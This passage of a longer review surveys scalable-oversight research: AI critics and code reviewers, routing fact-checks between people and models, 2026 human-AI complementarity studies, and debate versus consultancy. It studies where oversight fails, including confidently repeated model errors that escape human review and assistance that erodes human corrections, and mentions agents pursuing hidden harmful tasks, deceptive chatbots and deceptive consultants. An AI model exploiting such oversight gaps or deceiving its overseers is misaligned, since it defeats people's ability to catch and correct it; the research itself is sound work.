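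McAleese and colleagues also tested human-AI teams by giving contractors a draft critique from CriticGPT to edit. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. The edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by contractors alone, but no more than those by CriticGPT alone.

The contractors did help by deleting comments. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT alone, though more than contractors alone. CriticGPT could also avoid false alarms by commenting less, but it would then miss more real bugs. When McAleese and colleagues varied how much it commented, no setting caught as many real bugs with as few false alarms as the teams did.

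They also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and nobody checked independently whether those problems were real.

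McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that all raters share. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial in which four people who saw the same AI critique rated a conference submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped people recognise the same merits, or it may have biased them towards the same number. Four ratings are too few to tell which, but if the critique did bias them, averaging the ratings would not remove the error.

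### From experiments to everyday use

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by late 2025 an AI reviewer was checking every proposed change to OpenAI's own code. CriticGPT was unsuitable for this because it was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs.

The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

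P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers therefore often find the comments worth acting on, but these rates don't measure how often the comments are right or how many bugs the reviewer misses.

Checking a critique can be slow and difficult even for experts. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code and discovering only after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to evaluate comments on other people's code, and they also found the comments hard to judge. Trębacz had also begun to see developers treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe, and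 the written account calls over-reliance "a serious risk".

Anthropic runs a similar system on nearly every change to its code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 54% of changes receive substantive comments, up from 16% before. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, and a person still decides whether to approve each change. The low error rate is reassuring if engineers look closely enough to recognise a wrong finding.

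In grading mathematical proofs, AI has moved from helping raters to replacing them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find problems in proofs. At first, human annotators checked the problems it reported, which was easier than searching each proof from scratch. Then a model took over that check, and the last two rounds of training used no human labels for new proofs. Checking the reported problems was necessary because the first model could otherwise earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

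OpenAI likewise used a model with web access to look for factual errors in GPT-5's answers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), human raters agreed with this grader on 75% of claims. Researchers examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the humans did. A developer with such a grader might reasonably question the need for human raters.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

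A rater who is worse overall can still be better on some items. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to real users. A typical example, from an answer about green lakes, is that nitrogen and phosphorus act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference answer.

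The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain's team had trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs that broke the required format, and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority, which could range from 0.5 to 1 and was fairly well calibrated.

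The human raters came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and were not specialists in fact-checking. They could search the web themselves. Bridgers (2024) had described the project in *Scalable Oversight* as a form of sandwiching. In the first round, individual raters averaged 75.1%.

Jain's team then combined the human and AI verdicts by routing, which means choosing one or the other for each item. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority vote otherwise.

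| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| Human majority vote | 80.6 |
| AI alone | 87.7 |
| Routed, people without help | 89.3 |
| Routed, people with evidence only | 91.3 |

An appendix to the paper gives the accuracy of the first human majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but the AI's accuracy was higher than both figures.

The rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority vote 71.3%. If s is the share of items sent to people, and h and a are the human and AI accuracies on those items, then:

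Gain over the AI alone = s(h − a)

Here the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams tend to do well when the person is better at the task than the AI. Routing identifies the items on which the person is better, even when the AI is better overall.

This works only if the AI has low confidence in the answers it is likely to get wrong. The published figures imply that it made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, which people never saw. Perfect raters on the other 280 sentences would therefore have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. If a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every run, much as the 2022 assistant kept rejecting the right answer about Lewin, that answer would receive a high confidence score and people would not review it.

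Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences, though a range of thresholds gave better results than the AI alone.

### Why quotations worked better than verdicts

The AI was worse than people on the routed sentences, so its help might have made raters less accurate. To test this, Jain's team divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output with warnings that it could be misleading. The table gives averages for individual raters on the 280 routed sentences.

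| Accuracy (%) | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The last figure in each row can be calculated from the other two, because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Reasoning and verdicts gave raters the most help when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

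Suppose a rater is checking the claim that a museum opened in 1912. The AI quotes a passage from a page it found, according to which a museum society formed in 1912 and the building opened in 1915, but it wrongly concludes that the claim is accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation can notice the later date, but one who has already seen the AI's verdict and confident explanation may read the quotation as support for 1912. Withholding the verdict and explanation lets the rater benefit from the AI's search without seeing its faulty conclusion.

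This separation is especially useful on the routed sentences, where the AI's conclusions were wrong about 40% of the time. The AI's quotations usually gave raters useful material when its conclusion was right, and could still be accurate and relevant when it was wrong. The AI had to copy them word for word from the search results, so it could not invent a source to support its conclusion.

Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was correct, and did not check whether the evidence was good. Some of the AI's errors may have come from poor searches, and misleading quotations could do harm in those cases. The scores of 64.0% and 61.5% did not differ significantly, so the experiment showed no sign of harm, though a small harm is still possible.

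Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and a confidence score without any reasoning. This is surprising because every routed sentence had a score of 62% or less, and the researchers had told raters to treat the score roughly as the chance that the AI was right. Following a 60% verdict makes sense for someone who would otherwise guess, but these raters averaged 67% accuracy on their own. They may not have known that they were better than the AI. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the AI's errors. That drop was just short of statistical significance, so bare verdicts may not be safe either.

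Withholding the verdict was not enough to help raters. Search results without the selected quotations took raters the longest to use and made no significant difference to accuracy. Showing two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts also didn't help, and accuracy averaged 64.9%. Raters in that condition had twice as much text to read as in any other, and they may have ignored it.

In a separate test, raters received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

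To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the team ran the evidence-only condition again with 264 people. Individuals averaged 75.1% on the routed sentences and the majority vote reached 84.5%, which produced the combined score of 91.3%. Voting added nine points even though everyone had seen the same quotations, so many of the errors individuals still made were not shared by most raters.

### When raters improve

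Practice explains part of the 91.3% score. The additional round was open to earlier participants, while the 89.3% score used ratings from the first round. Jain's team later retested the pool and found that unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the routed sentences.

For these more experienced raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence score, now lowered their accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still beat the AI alone, scoring 90.3% overall when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations. Unaided raters thus achieved about half of the two-point gain that had seemed to come from evidence, though the rounds differed in the number of ratings per sentence.

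Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. Better raters may also have been more likely to return, which would have raised the average without anyone learning. Either way, help that works for beginners may not work for people who do the job for months. An experienced rater can probably find the useful pages unaided, and so gains little from quotations. But that rater can still give up a correct answer after reading a persuasive wrong verdict.

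The gain also depends on the AI. If its accuracy on the routed sentences rose from 60.5% to 75%, an experienced individual rater at 74.1% would no longer add anything there, though a majority vote might. If its confidence predicted its errors better, people would see more of its mistakes, and the gain could grow. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target", and the pairing they measured has already changed. The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model by 2026 standards.

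### Evidence that a layperson can read

Almost anyone can understand a quotation about fertiliser and algae. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied claims of a similar kind with 208 online workers, who could click to open the two documents behind each AI prediction. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when the AI also gave an explanation but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak, which protects people only from explanations they can recognise as weak.

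Easy access probably mattered as well. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people followed links to an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, people tried to guess how trustworthy each document was, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Raters therefore have to decide whether to believe a passage as well as understand it.

A line from the package leaflet that names her painkiller would help the patient with the blood-pressure tablets. A quotation from a clinical trial would help her much less, because she would need to know whether the participants had similar kidney function and took similar doses. Recchia's freelancers had the same difficulty with pages on evidence law, and Trębacz needed an hour to confirm a comment on code she had written herself.

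An assistant could explain what such evidence means, but it would then be supplying reasoning again, and reasoning with a verdict is what misled Jain's raters. When people understand less of the evidence, they need more of the AI's interpretation, and it becomes harder to help them without also telling them what to conclude. Evidence-only help is therefore best supported for short factual claims, where people need the least interpretation. For a research plan, there may be no passage to quote that would show whether the plan is good.

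## Tests of human-AI teams across many tasks in 2026

In Rishub Jain's fact-checking experiment, routing the AI's least confident verdicts to unaided people raised accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone. The claims were short, and anyone could look them up. Overseers also have to judge whether an agent is sabotaging its task or a chatbot is lying, which a web search can seldom settle. In 2026, two larger studies tested routing and assistance on a much wider range of tasks. Jain also led both of these, through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and the results were mostly disappointing for the approach he favours.

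### Routing across nine benchmarks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, facts that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times and took its most common answer. About 420 online workers answered the same questions, with at least three people per question. They could search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI, so "unaided" here means only that they worked without the researchers' own assistant.

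Xu and colleagues left one source, a set of simple factual questions, out of the routing analysis because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set confidence thresholds and measured accuracy on the other 952. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% on these, a majority vote of people 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%. The best rule's gain over GPT-5-mini was 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

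People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 85 questions (8.9%). Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 77.8%, but the routing rule sent only nine of the 85 questions to people. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 77% on questions that only it got right, 65% on those that only people got right, and lowest, at 52%, on those that both missed.

Referring the model's least confident answers to people therefore gives them many questions they can't answer either. Xu and colleagues picked out 122 test questions on which the model was especially unsure, and the model's answer and the human answer were both wrong on 57 of them. Taking the human answer on all 122 would have corrected 19 of the model's errors but replaced 22 of its right answers with wrong ones. Even a confidence threshold chosen using the test questions themselves would have reached only 69.5% accuracy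 overall.

Better calibration would not solve this, because routing needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the wrong answers. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing or adjusting the model's confidence, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5.

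People had the most to add on some of the same transcripts, those from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does routine office work and may also be pursuing a harmful hidden task. The opportunity there was 21.9%, and routing captured none of it. The answer key may account for part of that figure, because Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript as honest if the hidden task had failed. If an agent tried and failed, anyone who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong.

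### Two candidate answers or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the low-confidence questions. In one, called top-2 assistance, GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

About two thirds of this gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, human accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, not a significant change. Even on those questions, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. After a majority vote, accuracy improved much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

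For subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions where its confidence was below 80%, and could override its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one. This method aims to use human effort only on the steps where the model needs it.

Delegation worked best on questions that chain several facts together, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. On 20 such questions, it scored 55%, against 45% for unaided people and 30% for GPT-5-mini alone. On 16 questions about long stories, delegation scored 62.5%, against 37.5% for unaided people. But GPT-5-mini alone also scored 62.5%, and almost none of the story subtasks went to people, so the model probably did nearly all of the work.

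On deception, delegation got all 17 test questions wrong, although unaided majorities had got nine right. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the question into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues suggest prompts that keep the original question in view, which might fix this failure. The method would still rely on the model to choose the relevant subtasks, which is a weakness when the purpose is to catch a model misbehaving.

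### Safety tasks on which people and models disagree

Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to an overseer's work. Their 3,957 questions come from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for instance, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three of the 416 online raters answered each question in each condition, and the study took their most common answer as the committee's verdict. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

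Unaided committees scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. A perfect choice between their answers would have scored 78.0%, an opportunity of 12.7 percentage points over Sonnet alone. Pairing Sonnet with a second model would have offered less than pairing it with people. On the questions held out for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and unaided people.

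Some of this opportunity is luck, because it includes lucky guesses and about half of the questions had only two possible answers. No router could predict which guesses would be right. Unaided committees scored 46% on the test questions about reply preferences and 47% on those about chatbot deception, no better than chance.

Other disagreements are too lopsided to be due to chance. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On the safe tasks in the same group, people needlessly refused 15 instructions that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet needlessly refused one that people accepted. People were more cautious overall, and this made them right more often than Sonnet when the two disagreed. People were less suspicious than Sonnet of reports by an AI trading agent that had received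 insider tips. They correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet flagged as deceptive, and wrongly flagged only two that it cleared.

A difference between people and a model may not last, though. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, raters marked several statements per question as true or false. Where Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. Nearly all of these questions have exactly one true statement, so a developer might remove much of the human advantage by telling the model this.

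### How help removed the corrections

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help to reduce over-reliance. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with short explanations, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest blank. It could then divide unresolved subtasks further before drafting an answer for the rater to review.

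The table compares assisted and unaided committees on the same questions. The accuracies on questions the model got right and the scores of a perfect chooser with assisted raters are calculated from the published figures.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions | Model right | Model wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5 | 76.3 | 36.7 | 78.0 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7 | 83.6 | 20.6 | 72.4 |
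| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5 | 77.6 | 36.2 | 76.6 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5 | 89.1 | 21.8 | 71.4 |

The correction rate, which is accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, was much lower with either kind of help. Committees with subtasks were two points more accurate than unaided ones, but the best score a team could reach by combining their answers with Gemini's was five points lower, because their errors had come to resemble the model's.

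Seeing an alternative did not make raters much better at spotting a wrong answer. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one on chatbot deception, and 16% on reply preferences. Raters could not see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so its explanations presumably influenced them.

In one example, a chatbot had given a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, it replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters called the reply deceptive. Sonnet offered two candidate answers. It supported "not deceptive" by saying that the chatbot truthfully lacked the information, and it explained "deceptive" more tentatively. Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive".

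The subtasks often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers in advance and left no subtask blank in 86.5% of sessions. In another case, raters compared two replies to a writer who worried that streaming had changed the art. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, but Gemini had already answered both questions in favour of the same reply, so steps that looked like deliberation mostly repeated its own preference. All three assisted raters agreed with Gemini, while the user and all three unaided raters had preferred the other reply.

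Committee accuracy on detailed plans that a robot should have refused fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. A developer who uses people to catch dangerous behaviour would miss more of it with either kind of help.

### Where routing worked

Shi and colleagues then tried to pick the better answer for each question. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which makes the method look better than it is. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better single source.

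The models' stated confidence was again a large part of the problem. Its AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, so it was somewhat informative, but not enough to choose reliably between the model and people. Consistency across repeated answers did not solve the problem either. On unsafe robot tasks, 39 corrections that people could have made were blocked because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. One rule, fitted to Gemini and unaided people, always chose Gemini and so missed all 418 available corrections.

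The average hides some successes because it weights each dataset equally and compares the team with whichever source did better on that dataset. Across all 3,163 test questions, a simple rule that chose between Sonnet and unaided people beat Sonnet by 0.9 points. Judging by the published scores, nearly all of this gain came from the two factual datasets, which cover web-searchable facts and cultural knowledge. Small gains and losses on the other six datasets roughly cancelled out.

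The earlier study fits this pattern. Routing helped most there on web-searchable facts, where it raised the score from 86.7% to 88.3%. This matches the 1.6-point gain in fact-checking, but it rests on three questions. Xu and colleagues read the 12 web-searchable questions that people got right and the model got wrong, and found that each needed a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film Catherine Deneuve had produced. The fact-checking gain seems to carry over to other tasks where people can look up the answer, but the two studies give little reason to expect it elsewhere.

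Even on the web-searchable facts, using a better model raised the score more than adding people did. Sonnet scored 81.2% alone and about 86% when the best rules combined it with unaided people. Gemini scored 89.2% alone, and adding people raised that by at most 0.4 points.

### How far the results reach

The larger study's comparisons of assisted and unaided raters are not causal estimates. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate online study, and their records don't show that they assigned participants at random, so people in one condition may have been more careful or more able than those in another. The researchers also found and corrected two mistakes in their data. Old ratings had given unaided committees about seven votes per question on one dataset instead of three, which made assistance look less helpful than it was. On another dataset, an overly strict program had discarded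 a quarter of the unaided answers, making assistance look more helpful than it was.

All of the raters were crowd workers. Specialists might correct more errors in science questions or agent transcripts, and might be harder to talk out of a right answer, but neither study tested this.

The assistants also lacked web search on the two factual datasets, although the models had it when the researchers scored them alone. Committees that saw candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than unaided committees on web-searchable facts, and bad advice from an assistant without search is a likely reason. The lack of search may also explain some of the drop in the correction rate, but it can't explain why people accepted more unsafe robot plans, because judging those plans didn't require a search.

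The choice of datasets matters most for claims about stronger models. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding backdoors in code and another about models that game their rewards, on which the model scored 95.8% and 96%, respectively. Rishub Jain had set a similar target of tasks on which both people and AI score below 70% in a funding appeal, *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*.

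This makes sense for developing methods, because nobody can improve on a model that makes no mistakes. But it means the 12.7% opportunity applies to tasks selected for the model's failures. On the backdoor test, the model's errors leave room for a gain of at most 4.2 points. If people corrected 36.7% of those errors, as unaided committees did with Sonnet's, the opportunity would be about 1.5 points.

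If researchers repeated the study with a stronger model and again kept only tasks on which it scored below 70%, they might still find an opportunity of 12% or 13%, even if such tasks had become a tiny part of what people use models for. The selection rule would have produced the steady figure, which could be mistaken for evidence that people were keeping up. Testing what happens as models improve would require fixing the set of tasks first, then running weaker and stronger models on all of them. Shi and colleagues tested two main models of similar overall accuracy, and they write that their experiments don't establish what will happen with superhuman systems.

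### The case for keeping people involved

Both teams still think complementarity is worth pursuing. On each of the eight datasets, people corrected some errors that Sonnet and Gemini shared, which suggests that people have information or habits of judgement that these models lack. Jain and colleagues make a similar argument in a post about their fact-checking work. A commenter objected that human control in the physical world leaves an AI more exposed to manipulation than control built into its own decision-making.

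The evidence for replacing people with a larger panel of AI judges is weak. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, reports that AI judges make correlated errors, so nine of them are worth only about two independent votes. Adding judges didn't help, and better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Human errors overlapped less with Sonnet's errors than Gemini's errors did, so people could in principle add something that another model would not. It is difficult to preserve that contribution and to know when to use it.

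Shi and colleagues propose asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They also want more tests of showing raters evidence without a verdict, which helped beginners check facts in Jain's study. Because confidence scores hide errors a model makes consistently, they recommend testing any new form of help on wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence. For models that outperform people, they suggest having AI produce evidence, tests or subtasks that people can verify even when they could not have produced the answer. None of these ideas has yet shown a gain across a range of tasks like theirs.

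In 2026 Jain left Google DeepMind to pursue this programme at Sampura Research, a nonprofit he co-founded. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given or pledged about $11 million. Sampura Research's job advertisement, *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, describes the aim as better "judges", which can be people, models or a combination. According to the advertisement, the flaws of today's judges will probably get worse and harder to notice as models improve.

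Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes the project as a response to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura plans a public leaderboard that compares hybrid judges with people alone and with AI alone. It then wants to study how to use the best judges in training and monitoring, and to extend the work from yes-or-no verdicts to open-ended tasks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that general benchmarks are the right tool and would prefer tests designed for particular uses, as with medicines. Jain and his co-founder Joshua Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI, but they want to test what people can add before ruling them out.

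## Debates between models as help for a weaker judge

In several of the experiments so far, reading arguments for both sides of a question did not reliably make raters more accurate. Neither side had to rebut the other's argument, so a rater who missed a flaw got no help in finding it. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out the flaw.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game between two models in front of a human judge. Suppose the judge is the patient with the blood-pressure tablets:

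1. Both models receive her question, which is whether she can safely add the painkiller.
2. Each model takes an answer, one "yes" and the other "no". Irving and colleagues let the models choose, but most experimenters assign the answers so that exactly one debater is right.
3. The models take turns making statements. The first argues that many people take both drugs. The second quotes a warning about kidney problems, and the first replies that the warning applies only to long-term use.
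4. The patient reads the exchange and decides which model won.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, so each does best by exposing the other's weak points.

Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to keep its story consistent with everything the judge can check, while its opponent needs to show only one contradiction. Whether the claim holds depends on the judge as well as the debaters. If the patient can't tell whether the reply about long-term use answers the warning, a false reply may persuade them as well as a true one.

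Irving and colleagues wanted to train models on judges' verdicts, but most experiments test only whether a judge who reads a debate reaches the right answer.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. If raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer imitates a model trained this way. Michael and colleagues had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time so that judges started from even odds, as they do in a debate.

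Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, whereas one who always believes an ordinary assistant with 85% accuracy scores 85%. If debate beats consultancy, the opponent has limited the harm a deceptive adviser can do. The judge might still have done as well without either kind of help, so a good experiment also measures how well the judge does alone.

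### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In the first experiments, judges did about as well without the debaters' arguments as with them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to argue for the right answer and for a wrong one, then showed both arguments to judges who had not read the whole text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, with the same result.

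Michael and colleagues allowed more rounds and recruited better debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 came from New York University's debate team. They used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading benchmark in the 2022 experiment. Debaters read the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge saw only those quotations and the arguments, and decided when to end the debate.

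Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). They also needed fewer rounds in debates, 2.7 on average compared with 4.0 in consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through and the group of participants changed over time.

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. Now suppose that the consultant has the right answer in a share p of cases and that judges behave as they did before:

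Accuracy with a consultant = 0.88p + 0.60(1 − p)

When p is about 0.86, this equals the 84% that debate achieved. If the consultant were more reliable than that, the judge would be right more often with the consultant alone than with debate. But the judge would still accept two in five wrong answers, which oversight is meant to prevent.

Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to help the judge and better consultants to do more harm. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. The prediction's weak point is that dishonest debaters would improve too.

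When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. It also quoted less of the story than people did and kept repeating the same passages.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find that debates between models helped both human and AI judges, again on QuALITY with the text hidden from them. Making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate.

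Some of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two consultants never respond to each other. On easier questions, an AI judge scored 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder ones, the scores were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Letting the two sides respond to each other therefore added almost nothing on the easier questions and nearly four points on the harder ones.

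### When the judge can see everything

When a text is hidden from the judge, the debaters can make up for this by quoting from it. Human overseers of a far more capable model would also be weaker than the model in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where there may be nothing to quote. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of two-option questions, most of them without a hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

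Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat the judge answering alone. When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though every judge did better reading the text than relying on debate. On text-only questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant gain, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate without it.

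Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They also suspect that AI judges are at a disadvantage because their training prepared them to answer questions rather than assess debates.

A second analysis covered cases in which the model had argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This open form of consultancy is closer to ordinary use and to the chats in the 2022 experiment. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges usually accepted a lone consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

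Debate raised the correction rate but lowered accuracy on the answers that were already right. With a model that is right 84% of the time, each percentage point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancels a gain of more than five points on its wrong ones. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same loss would cancel a gain of 49 points.

### Human judges with opinions of their own

People who oversee models often already have a view on the question, unlike the judges in Michael's experiment, who had no view about an unfamiliar story until the debate began. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could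 ask questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both the sceptics and the other judges, while consultancy helped the sceptics and harmed the others. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

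Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. It was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who always stated 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the judges scored after debates.

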